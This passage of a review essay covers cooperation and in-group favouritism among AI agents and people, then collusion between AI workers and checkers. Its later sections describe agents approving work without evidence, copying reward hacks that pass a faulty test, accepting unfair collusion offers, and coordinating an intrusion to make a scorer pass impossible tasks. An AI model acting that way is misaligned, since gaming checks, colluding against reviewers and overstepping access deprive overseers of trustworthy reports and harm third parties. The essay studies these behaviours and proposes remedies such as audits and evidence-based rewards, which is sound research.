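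Cogito didn't fit the pattern, since it cooperated most when it faced only opponents. It also did worst on questions about the rules and the other player's behaviour, and Tonini and Galke suspect it didn't understand the game well. That may be right, but with only three models, one exception weakens the pattern considerably.

### What makes agents favour their own group?

A team name alone influences agents less than earlier experiments suggested. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Chen then tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models on one-off decisions that differed in a single respect.

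When agents lost nothing by giving points away, most models strongly favoured their own group based on its name alone, typically by about 6 points out of 10. This fell to about 2 when they could keep points for themselves. What the agents had seen in earlier rounds then mattered much more, adding between 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the OpenAI models. This favouritism extended to strangers with the same group name.

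To find out why, Chen replaced the real history of the ten rounds with invented histories. The table shows how many more points the agents then gave to a member of their own group than to a member of the other group.

| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | Own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
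| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

The agents mostly copied what they had seen their group do. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions in the original experiment, which looked completely fair, but it had begun with even splits and never saw any other custom. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own. An individual's past behaviour could also outweigh group membership. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy to it and an outsider had been generous, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the outsider.

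These results are strongest for the more capable models. Wording the prompt more plainly removed the effect of history in some smaller models.

Chen also gave the agents something close to a common enemy. For five scripted rounds, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group. This had no general effect on favouritism across the models. GPT-4o favoured its own group by 2.4 points more than before, while GPT-5.1 favoured it by 2.0 points less. GPT-6 Astra reported a much stronger sense of belonging to its group but treated members it had never met exactly as before.

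Some agents preferred to get away from the enemy. In a version with a neutral third group, Chen let agents give up 3 of their 10 points to change groups. All the GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra agents did so, although none had said they would when asked. Most agents that left joined the neutral group. Leaving was sensible because their original group couldn't stop the attacks, so the experiment doesn't show what agents would do if they could win by staying together.

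A threat can also make agents more hostile to outsiders. Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, simulated a town of 25 agents in two arbitrary groups for three days. They repeatedly inserted into the agents' memories statements that the other group threatened their safety and resources, their values and traditions, both or neither. Threats to safety and resources increased hostile acts more than threats to values did. A threat to values had no further effect when the agents also believed they were in physical danger.

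The researchers told the agents that they felt threatened, with statements such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B", but the agents hadn't suffered any attack. A hostile agent may therefore have partly been playing the role it had read about. Hostile acts became less frequent after the groups had spent time together without hostility, but the agents chose these meetings themselves, so it is harder to be sure that the contact caused the decline. The study measured hostility between the groups and doesn't show whether a threat made members more helpful to one another.

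### Willing but unskilled

An agent may want a joint effort to succeed and still be bad at it. Newer models provide some evidence about willingness. Perrault and Wilder had models choose work for themselves and for another model in a simulated economy, where an instance shuts down if it runs out of credits. Claude Fable 5.1 valued credits for almost any other model as highly as credits for itself. GPT-5.6 Sol did so only if the other model was a copy with the same memory or had similar goals. It was more generous to less similar models when its choices would be public.

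A single word could also affect whether GPT-5.6 Sol accepted its own shutdown. It often did so to give 10,000 credits to a copy that the prompt called its "continuation", but almost never when the prompt called the copy its "fork", although the two descriptions were otherwise identical. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' behaviour in one such setting may not predict their behaviour in another.

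*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of skill, because neither agent gains anything from the other's failure. It contains 652 programming tasks based on 12 real software libraries. In each task, two agents had to add different features to the same program, one feature each. They worked on separate copies and could see only their own assignment, but they could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and counted the task as a success only if both features worked. The features were always compatible, but they often required changes to the same parts of the program.

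Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that wrote both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four.

Some agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced the number of clashing edits but didn't measurably raise the success rate. In one case, two agents carefully agreed on which lines each would change but never discussed what values their code should use, so the merged program failed. Pairs that began with a plan had clashing edits in 29 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for the rest.

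Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures to find the causes. In 42 percent, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised, or made promises that its partner couldn't check. The remaining 26 percent were communication failures, such as leaving a direct question unanswered. An agent gained nothing by breaking a promise, because its own feature failed too, although this might look like free-riding.

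The comparison with a single agent is somewhat harsh because that agent knew both assignments and could see all its own changes, while each member of a pair had to rely on its partner's reports. Khatua and colleagues contrast the result with human teams, but they didn't test people under the same restrictions, and people might also have struggled.

Newer models may do better than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which date from 2025. Training and shared files may also help. The Avalon-M1 organisations had both and often beat a single agent, though largely because they used more computation.

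## Do people and AI agents cooperate when they face the same challenge?

People and AI agents can meet a challenge together, but adding agents doesn't reliably make a group more successful, and people may do less if they can rely on the agents. As *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) points out, most of the evidence comes from studies that pair one person with one machine. The collective-risk game allows larger groups, and researchers have used it both to have agents play for people and to have people and agents play in the same group.

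### Sending an agent to play

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used the six-player version with a target of 120 units and a risk of 90 percent. In some groups, participants played the game themselves. In others, each participant picked one of five simple programs to play in their place. Three programs gave 0, 2 or 4 units every round. A fourth gave only if the other five players had together given 10 units or less in the previous round, and the fifth only if they had given 10 or more. Other participants set an agent's rules themselves. The researchers also formed groups of three people and three agents, using agents from groups that had succeeded with these custom rules.

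| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 |
| Six agents that participants had picked | 13 of 15 |
| Six agents with participants' own rules | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 |

The groups made up only of agents did best, though with so few groups the difference could be chance. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that sending an agent works as a commitment, because the owner can't stop contributing in anger when others give little, as someone playing in person might. The agents were spending their owners' money, so only the people had a real stake. Payoffs were more unequal than when people played in person, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time.

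A larger follow-up found no such advantage. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, had 460 people play in groups of four, with a target of 80 units and a risk of 50 percent. Participants either played in person or programmed an agent to respond to the others' contributions and the size of the pool. In the first game, 37 of the 44 in-person groups reached the target, compared with 42 of the 71 that used agents. The gap was widest when players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, where 91 percent of in-person groups succeeded, compared with about half of those using agents. When players could give only 0, 2 or 4, there was no reliable difference.

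In the version with the wide gap, groups that used agents gave about as much on average as groups that didn't, but some gave more than they needed to and others fell short. Falling just short of the threshold doesn't help, because a group that raises 78 units runs the same risk as one that raises nothing. Four people who see the pool at 76 before the last round can each add 1 to reach the threshold, but owners of agents couldn't change the program until the game was over.

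The participants then learned that they would play again with the same group. Owners whose agents had failed now programmed them to give more, while groups that had failed in person tended to give even less. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that delegation could therefore help sustain cooperation over time. But only seven groups had failed in person, and the participants played only two games.

The two experiments differ in risk, group size and the amounts players could give, so it isn't clear why their results disagree. The risk matters a lot because at 50 percent an equal split only breaks even, so a group that missed the target hadn't necessarily made a mistake.

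### Sharing a group with agents

The mixed groups in the 2022 experiment did no better than groups of people, even though their agents came from successful groups. In the mixed groups that reached the target, the agents gave about 8 percent more than the people did. In the groups that failed, agents and people gave almost the same amount.

The people often believed otherwise. In the failed groups, 12 of 15 human players thought people had contributed more than the agents, compared with 16 of 33 in the successful groups. Most participants couldn't tell which players were agents, so these beliefs can't have come from watching the agents play. Worchel suspected that former rivals blame each other when a joint project fails. Something similar may happen between people and agents, though 15 people are very little evidence.

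*The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason why generous agents might not make a group more successful. Suppose three people and three agents face a 90 percent risk of losing all their money unless three of the six each contribute a tenth of theirs. If the agents always contribute, the group is already safe, and a person who contributes gives up a tenth for nothing. If the agents never contribute, the group needs all three people. When two of them contribute, the third keeps 90 percent by contributing too, but only 10 percent on average by holding back.

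In a mathematical model, simulated players copied whoever earned more. They contributed less when the agents were generous, and more when the agents were stingy and the risk was high. But when the target required five of the six players to contribute, generous agents encouraged the others by bringing it within reach.

The simulated players stand in for people, who may behave differently. In the experiment's successful mixed groups, people more often gave the maximum of 4 units than in all-human groups, but they also more often gave nothing. Some people seem to have given more when grouped with agents, while others relied on the agents to give.

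People may not care whether a member of their group is an AI if they can't see who gives what. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, tested this with 236 participants in a public-goods game. Each group had three people and a program, which was labelled either a human or an AI. The players saw only the group's total contribution. Average contributions under the two labels differed by less than 1 token out of 100, and the analysis ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens. The analysis didn't account for group members influencing one another, so the true margin is probably somewhat wider.

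This isn't strong evidence that people accept an AI as a partner, because the program's behaviour had no detectable effect either. Participants gave about as much when it contributed everything as when it contributed nothing. They probably couldn't tell what the fourth player was doing, whatever its label. In a survey afterwards, they described the AI as fair and trustworthy, but more of a tool than a teammate.

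### Advice from outside the group

An AI can also influence a group without playing. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which 1,283 people, in groups of about five, tried to prevent a flood in each of five rounds. Each player received 10 tokens per round, and the group had to give an average of 6 per player. If it gave less, there was an 80 percent chance that everyone would lose their remaining tokens for that round. After making a first choice, some players talked to a language model and could then change that choice.

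Groups without an adviser reached the target in an average of 3.75 of the five rounds. The average was 4.2 to 4.3 rounds when advisers encouraged giving and 2.0 to 2.5 when they encouraged keeping tokens. The benefit of cooperative advice faded after the first round, but the harm from selfish advice lasted throughout the game.

Møller and colleagues conclude that selfishness may be easier to entrench than cooperation, but at least part of the difference has simpler explanations. The selfish advisers asked for larger changes, typically 2 or 3 tokens less, while the cooperative ones asked for about 1 token more. Groups without an adviser also gave 6.3 tokens on average, just above what they needed, so a small drop was enough to make many fail. The advisers had nothing at stake, and the selfish advice hurt even the people who received it, reducing their average bonus from $0.68 to about $0.50.

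### Cooking with a person

In these games, players have to decide how much to give up for the group. Players don't face that choice in the cooking game Overcooked, because both cooks want the same score. Overcooked instead tests whether an agent can work with a person at all.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why agents that trained only with each other may struggle with people. An opponent's mistake helps an agent in a competitive game, but a partner's mistake in a joint task hurts it, particularly if the agent was counting on the best move. Suppose a person is near the plates and a finished soup, while the agent is near a pot that needs another onion. Because of the kitchen's layout, it would be quickest for the person to fetch the onion and the agent to serve the soup. An agent that expects this will go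 for a plate, but the person will probably reach for one too.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games played by people in each of five kitchens, trained a program to imitate them, and then trained an agent to work with that program. When paired with real people, this agent scored higher in most kitchens than agents trained only with other agents. Its advantage was smaller with real people than with simulated ones, and statistically clear in only some kitchens.

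An agent can learn to cooperate with people without training on recordings of them. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with a varied set of artificial partners, including copies of those partners saved early in their training, when they still played badly. When paired with people, the agent scored higher than agents that had trained with copies of themselves or with an imitation of people. The human players also strongly preferred it.

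A newer method prepares agents for unfamiliar kitchens as well as unfamiliar partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a set of partners in many computer-generated kitchens, then trained the final agent with those partners. The agent also had to predict what would happen next, which is hard to do without anticipating the partner. Seventy-three people then played with this agent and five others in two kitchens. The new agent got the highest scores, although it had not trained in either kitchen and four of the other agents had. Participants also rated it the best at adapting to them, and found it less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

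These ratings come from short games and measure whether an agent is a good cooking partner. They don't show whether people would keep supporting the agent if they had to give something up to do so.

### Who gets the machine's money?

The cooks share a score, but the agent has much less at stake than this suggests, because it gains nothing from another soup once its training is over. In the collective-risk games, some of the people could lose real money, while the agents playing with them only followed rules.

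This difference affects how people treat machines. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) reviewed the instructions of 160 experiments and found that 132 never told participants what would happen to the machine's earnings. They then had about 900 people choose between ways of dividing money with a partner, and varied who would receive the partner's share.

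| Partner | Who received the partner's money | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The partner | 30% |
| Machine | Another participant | 24% |
| Machine | The programmer | 24% |
| Machine | The machine | 13% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9% |
| Machine | The instructions didn't say | 14% |

Much of the reluctance to share with machines is therefore reasonable, because money given to a program with no human behind it benefits nobody. When participants did not know who received the machine's earnings, they behaved much as if the machine kept the money. Experiments that leave out this information may underestimate how well people would treat an agent that works for someone else. In the server example, both companies' agents have owners who lose money while the server is down.

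People don't always cooperate with agents they like. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play prisoner's dilemmas. Some groups played with other people, and others played with language-model agents that the researchers openly described as machines. The players exchanged messages before each choice and changed partners every round. The researchers instructed some agents to be helpful, some to be selfish, and some to be fair while slightly favouring themselves.

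People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people, and less often with the other two kinds of agent. The helpful agents always kept their promises. Participants rated them as more trustworthy and likeable than human partners, but took advantage of them more. Even with the fair agents, people broke their promises more often than with other people.

This game had no outside challenge. A common danger might not have protected the helpful agents, because players in Terrucha and colleagues' model contribute least when generous agents can meet the target alone.

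### Who counts as "us"?

A shared task can lead people to side with a machine, even against other people. In *Our Robots, Our Team*, Marlena Fraune (2020) had 81 people compete in teams of humans and robots. Participants favoured teammates over opponents and humans over robots, but the team mattered more. They therefore favoured robots on their own team over humans on the other, which isn't entirely reassuring. Each team had a name, a joint goal and a rival, so the experiment can't show which of these led participants to favour their teammates.

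AI agents may see themselves and people as separate groups. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 64 language-model agents into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients. The agents favoured their own group when all the recipients were agents, but this favouritism disappeared when the prompt described the other group as human. It could return when an agent wasn't sure that the other party was human.

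The researchers think that the models have learned a norm of treating people fairly that applies only when they believe a person is involved. That would explain the results, but no people took part, and the agents shared no task with the group they were judging. The experiment therefore shows how agents respond to a description of people, but not whether working with people would make agents count them as members of their own group.

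### AI as the common threat

People might also unite because they see AI itself as the challenge. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray (2020) argued that racial and religious differences seem less important when people compare themselves with machines. In their experiments, people who had thought about robot workers expressed less prejudice against other groups of people. In an economic simulation, they also set more equal wages for members of their own group and outsiders.

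This is closer to Gaertner and Dovidio's idea of redrawing the line between groups than to Sherif's common goals. Participants didn't have to do anything together, and the robots weren't attacking anyone. The studies suggest that machines can make people more aware of what they have in common, but not that people would share the work of dealing with a dangerous AI.

Worry about automation can also turn people against each other. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz, 2020) found that people in the United States and Europe who worried more about automation tended to view immigrants more negatively. In an experiment about layoffs, automation led participants to discriminate more against immigrant workers. The two sets of findings may be compatible. Someone who thinks of robots as a different kind of being may feel closer to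 other people, while someone who expects robots to take jobs has a new reason to compete for the jobs that are left.

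## When does a shared reward lead agents to collude against their overseers?

When a team earns its reward only if its work passes inspection, passing becomes a challenge its members share. They can meet it by doing good work or by getting bad work approved. Getting bad work approved is much easier if the inspector also benefits when the team succeeds.

### The cost of reporting a fault

Suppose one agent checks its teammates' work, and every member of the team, including the checker, receives a reward of 10 if the checker approves it. If the checker finds a fault that nobody else has noticed and reports it, it loses the 10. If it approves the work, it keeps the 10 but faces a 20 percent chance that someone will discover the false approval and impose a penalty, P. Approving is therefore worth 10 − 0.2 × P on average, and reporting is better for the checker only if P is more than 50. If the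 chance of discovery is 5 percent, P has to be more than 200.

An honest report makes the checker's teammates lose reward too. If the checker and four teammates would each lose 10, the teammates could together offer the checker up to 40 to stay silent, so silence could be worth up to 50 to it. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, the penalty for silence would then have to be more than 250 to deter it. A checker that favours its own group, as people often do, might need an even stronger reason to report.

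A larger share of the team's reward makes idling, the problem in Holmstrom's ten-member team, less attractive. But it also gives the checker more to lose by reporting a problem, so a reward large enough to keep the members working may also be large enough to stop the checker from reporting.

### Paying for silence

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper that led to a 1986 article, models an organisation with three levels. An agent does the work, a principal owns the results, and a supervisor sees more of the work than the principal does and reports on it. In one example, a worker makes parts, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. The owner has to pay on delivery, before learning the true quality.

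If the owner can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, a fixed wage is enough to keep the engineer honest, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. The owner can then base the worker's pay on the engineer's report.

The arrangement fails if the worker and the engineer can exchange favours that the owner can't see. Suppose a report of a fault reduces the worker's pay by 30. The worker would pay the engineer up to 30 to stay silent, and an engineer on a fixed wage gains by accepting any payment. In Tirole's example, the reports then contain no information, and the owner might as well not employ an engineer.

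To prevent such a deal, the owner must ensure that the supervisor gains at least as much from reporting as the agent would pay for silence. In this example, the owner must pay the engineer 30 for reporting a fault. If the worker can offer only favours, and the engineer values them at half of what the worker gives up to provide them, 15 is enough. The owner could instead reduce what the worker loses from a bad report, but that would also weaken the worker's reason to be careful. Tirole concludes that the possibility of hidden deals greatly restricts the incentives an organisation can use.

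The owner could recover some of the cost of the reporting bonus by lowering the engineer's basic wage. But Tirole assumes that supervisors dislike risk, so an engineer whose income depended on how many faults turned up would want extra pay. The bonus also works only if the engineer can't invent faults. Otherwise, a payment of 30 for each one would encourage false accusations.

A worker might also pay the engineer not to inspect at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and finds that the owner can ignore it if inspection is cheap and likely to reveal something.

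Tirole expected most of the hidden transfers to be favours rather than money. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers, and that superiors struggled to get reliable information from the foremen.

When an AI worker and an AI checker share a reward, the checker receives part of what the team gains from a false approval. The designer has therefore given the checker the same incentive a bribe would, even if the worker has no favours to offer.

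### When cooperation between workers helps the owner

Private agreements between workers can also benefit their employer. Holmström and Milgrom (1990), in *Regulating trade among agents*, examined when this happens, and Itoh (1991), in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, explains the result with the same model. In the model, two workers who dislike risk each have their own task. Their results depend on effort and luck, and the employer sees only the results.

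Suppose the employer pays each of the two workers 40 percent of the value of their own output, then switches to paying each of them 20 percent of the value of both outputs. If the workers can't see each other's effort, each now gets only half as much for working harder, so both do less. But if they can see it and hold each other to an agreement, they will agree to work as hard as before, because their joint pay still includes 40 percent of each output.

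Their pay is also less risky, since one worker's bad luck may be offset by the other's good luck. If their luck is independent, the variance of each worker's pay falls by half. The employer can then pay less for the same effort, because the workers need less compensation for risk.

The employer can instead compare the workers. If two salespeople cover the same territory, a bad month for both probably reflects the market, while a bad month for only one suggests a lack of effort. Comparison works better the more their results depend on the same outside conditions, but it fails if the workers can agree to slow down together.

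For the same effort, the best comparison scheme gives each worker's pay a variance of 0.16 × (1 − ρ²) times the variance of output, where ρ is the correlation between the workers' luck. Under cooperation, the multiple is 0.08 × (1 + ρ). For two identical workers, cooperation is therefore better for the employer when ρ is below 1/2, and comparison is better when it is above. If the workers can observe only what the employer observes, their private deals never help the employer, because they can only insure each other, which weakens their incentives.

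Making rewards less uncertain matters less for AI agents in training than for people, since a program doesn't need compensation for risk. Copies of one model are also likely to find the same tasks hard, which makes comparing their results more useful and agreements between them more harmful to the owner. But when agents are compared, one can also improve its relative result by sabotaging the other.

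### Two agents that check each other

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of language-model agents that check each other's work over ten rounds. In each round, both agents solve a task, exchange messages, and approve or reject the other's answer. The rules allow an agent to approve an answer only after reading the other's complete work log. These logs usually run from 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but each agent can send only about 1,000 per round, so an agent that follows the rules has to reject every answer.

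The agents then receive a joint score of 10 points for each correct verdict. Since about 87 percent of the answers are correct, approving an answer without reading the log earns 8.7 points on average, and rejecting it earns 1.3. The agents never approved each other's work in the first round, but over all ten rounds, both approved without the logs 65 percent of the time. Many had persuaded themselves to do so. In records from an earlier study of the same game, 98 of 100 agents wrote a private note relaxing the rule before they first broke it.

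Luo and colleagues call this collusion, but the shared reward didn't cause it. An agent that received points only for its own verdicts would face the same choice between 8.7 and 1.3 points. The agents also didn't need an agreement, because each could learn from its own scores that approving earned more points. The rule was also odd, because following it meant rejecting a lot of good work. Still, the faulty 13 percent of answers could now get through unchecked.

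A penalty for approving faulty work is hard to set because the penalty needed depends on how often the work is correct. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and approving a faulty answer loses a further λ. If a proportion *p* of answers are correct, approving without evidence earns *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ) on average, and rejecting without evidence earns 1 − 2*p*. Rejecting is better only if λ is more than (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*), which is about 11 when 87 percent of answers are correct and 36 when 95 percent are. If the penalty stays fixed, approving without checking therefore becomes more tempting as the workers improve.

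In a more serious case, agents coordinated against a check without any human telling them to. Luo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI coordinated an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that the agents were trying to get the evaluation's scorer to pass tasks that were impossible to solve. According to OpenAI, the causes included agents communicating without authorisation and adopting goals from one another. The incident shows that agents can work together against a check, but one case isn't enough to tell whether a shared reward makes them more likely to do so.

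### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also defeat a check one after another by copying what they see. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them based on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if its code gave the faulty test the wrong answer it expected.

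When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16. They could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round, 33 percent cheated, although the record was still empty. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who didn't get it.

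Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In later experiments, Vaid planted cheats in the record to control how many each agent saw. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
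| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

An accepted cheat might spread because agents infer from the label that cheating is allowed, or because they learn from the code how to pass. Vaid found evidence for both. When the record included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent, so the approval mattered. Copying probably remained common despite the penalty because every correct solution failed the faulty test, which left the cheat as the only example of code that passed.

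In another experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and left out the labels. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

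Warnings helped most when they came early. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied one that the record labelled as accepted. When the code was unlabelled, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

The agents that copied the cheat in Vaid's experiments weren't deliberately colluding. Each colluder benefits only if the others play their part or stay silent, but these agents could pass the faulty test whatever their teammates did. They also didn't need persuading, since a chat message from the cheater recommending the cheat had no effect. Opposed interests should stop colluders from helping each other, but an agent that was only copying a useful trick would have no reason to stop copying it.

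The difference matters for prevention because paying one colluder to report the others can break up an agreement, but an example can still spread after its author has been caught. Vaid didn't test a shared reward, so the experiments don't show whether one would make the copying worse.

Many models are also willing to collude deliberately, at least against other agents. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) found that ten of twelve models almost always accepted an offer to team up against other players, even though the prompt described the advantage as unfair. The other two refused, but they often accepted when the wording was neutral.

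### Keeping checkers honest

The most direct remedy is to reward the checker separately. A fixed reward removes the incentive to approve faulty work, but gives the checker no incentive to look carefully. Rewarding correct verdicts doesn't solve this, because if most work is good, a checker can do well by approving everything.

Luo and colleagues instead trained agents with a reward that depended on evidence. An agent that had received the complete log gained 1 point for a right verdict and lost 1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it lost 1 for approving and got 0 for rejecting, whether or not the answer was correct. After this training, both agents approved without the logs in 1 percent of rounds, down from 65 percent, and they solved about as many of their own tasks as before. When the message limit allowed agents to send the logs, approvals backed by a complete log rose from 40.5 to 50.5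 percent of verdicts, so the agents had not just learned to reject everything.

When the evidence can't reach the checker, agents that follow the rule reject every answer, including the 87 percent that are correct. Giving the checker a separate reward also removes its reason to help the team in other ways. In Jha and colleagues' number-sharing task, many agents stopped sending useful information when they received individual rewards.

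An organisation can also reward members who report collusion. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, give the example of a cartel of European truck makers that the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. One member, MAN, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. To put colluding AI agents in a prisoner's dilemma, Idowu and colleagues propose similar rules, under which the first agent to report the collusion escapes punishment and those that report later receive a reduced punishment.

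Such a reward can make up for a weak penalty. In the example with a share of 10 and a 20 percent chance of discovery, a penalty of 20 leaves a false approval worth 6 on average, so any reward above 6 makes reporting the better choice. But the reward must depend on proof, or it will encourage false reports. The reward may also have little effect on a model that gives its teammates' rewards as much weight as its own, as some did in Perrault and Wilder's experiments.

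Rewards for reporting can damage teamwork too. A checker that earns a bonus for each fault in submitted work has a reason to wait until a teammate submits the fault instead of warning them earlier, although Vaid's results suggest that early warnings are the most useful. Teammates may also share less unfinished work with an agent that could profit from reporting them. Harsh penalties may lead agents to avoid useful coordination as well as harmful collusion, because current methods, as Idowu and colleagues point out, struggle to tell the two apart.

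Rotation prevents a checker and the agents it checks from building a relationship. Tirole argued that long relationships make hidden deals easier to enforce, and that this helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Vaid's experiments offer some indirect support for replacing agents. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new problem's record was empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39 percent cheated, close to the 32 percent among agents that had never seen a cheat.

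A new checker lacks what the old one had learned about the work, though, and agents often coordinate badly with unfamiliar partners, as the Hanabi experiments showed. Luo and colleagues similarly note that restricting agents' memory of earlier rounds reduces unchecked approvals but makes the agents less useful on long tasks. Replacing a checker with another copy of the same model may also change little if the copy faces the same incentives.

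An independent audit probably harms teamwork the least, because the team can keep its shared reward. In the first example, raising the chance of discovery from 20 to 50 percent reduces the penalty needed to deter collusion from 50 to 20. The auditor must not share in the team's reward, or it would also have a reason to collude.

Even an effective reviewer may act too late to stop a cheat from spreading. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", went on to cheat themselves. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests, though teammates then have to wait longer to build on it. Deleting rejected work from the record might also help, but Vaid didn't test this, and it would keep teammates from learning from each other's honest failures.

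## What happens to cooperation once the challenge is over?

Once two rival teams have restored their shared server, they can go back to bidding against each other. The boys at Robbers Cave were throwing food again a few hours after working together at the water tank. Winning together can also give the winners something new to fight over. Suppose the teams' companies sue the firm that rented them the server and win damages. If they haven't agreed how to divide the money, they may fight each other over it.

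### Fighting over the winnings

Suppose each company hires lawyers, and its chance of getting all the money equals its share of what the two companies spend. A company that spends *x* while the other spends *y* can expect to end up with

100 × x/(x + y) − x.

If the other company spends 25, a company does best by also spending 25, which leaves it with 25 on average. Spending 15 would leave it with 22.5, and spending 35 would leave it with 23.3. The same is true for the other company, so in equilibrium each spends 25 and ends up with 25. They could have had 50 each if they had split the money and spent nothing, but if only one company spends nothing, the other can take nearly everything by spending very little.

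The prospect of this fight also weakens the original lawsuit. Suppose spending affects the chance of beating the server firm in the same way, and each company chooses its own contribution. If the companies know they will split the damages equally, winning is worth 50 to each, while the server firm stands to lose 100. In equilibrium, the companies spend about 11 in total, the firm spends about 22, and the companies win one time in three. If they expect to fight over the money, winning is worth only 25 to each. They then spend 4 in total, the firm spends 16, and the companies win one time in five. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in arms*, derive these results for a prize of any size. An opponent can therefore gain from making allies distrust each other, even if it can't persuade either to change sides.

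### Former allies in the laboratory

People who have faced an opponent together might go easy on each other afterwards out of loyalty. Ke and colleagues tested this with students in Munich. In each round, two allies competed with a lone opponent for 450 tokens. Each player could spend up to 250 tokens, and the winning side was drawn at random, with chances proportional to spending. In some sessions, winning allies split the prize equally. In others, they had to compete for it in a second contest. Pairs of strangers who had not been allies also competed for the same prize.

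Ke and colleagues found that former allies fought each other harder than strangers did, and that allies who expected this fight put less effort into beating their opponent. *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (Max Planck Society, 2012) reports that even allies who knew they would share the prize peacefully spent only half as much between them as the lone opponent did. Theory predicts this ratio because each ally stands to gain only half the prize.

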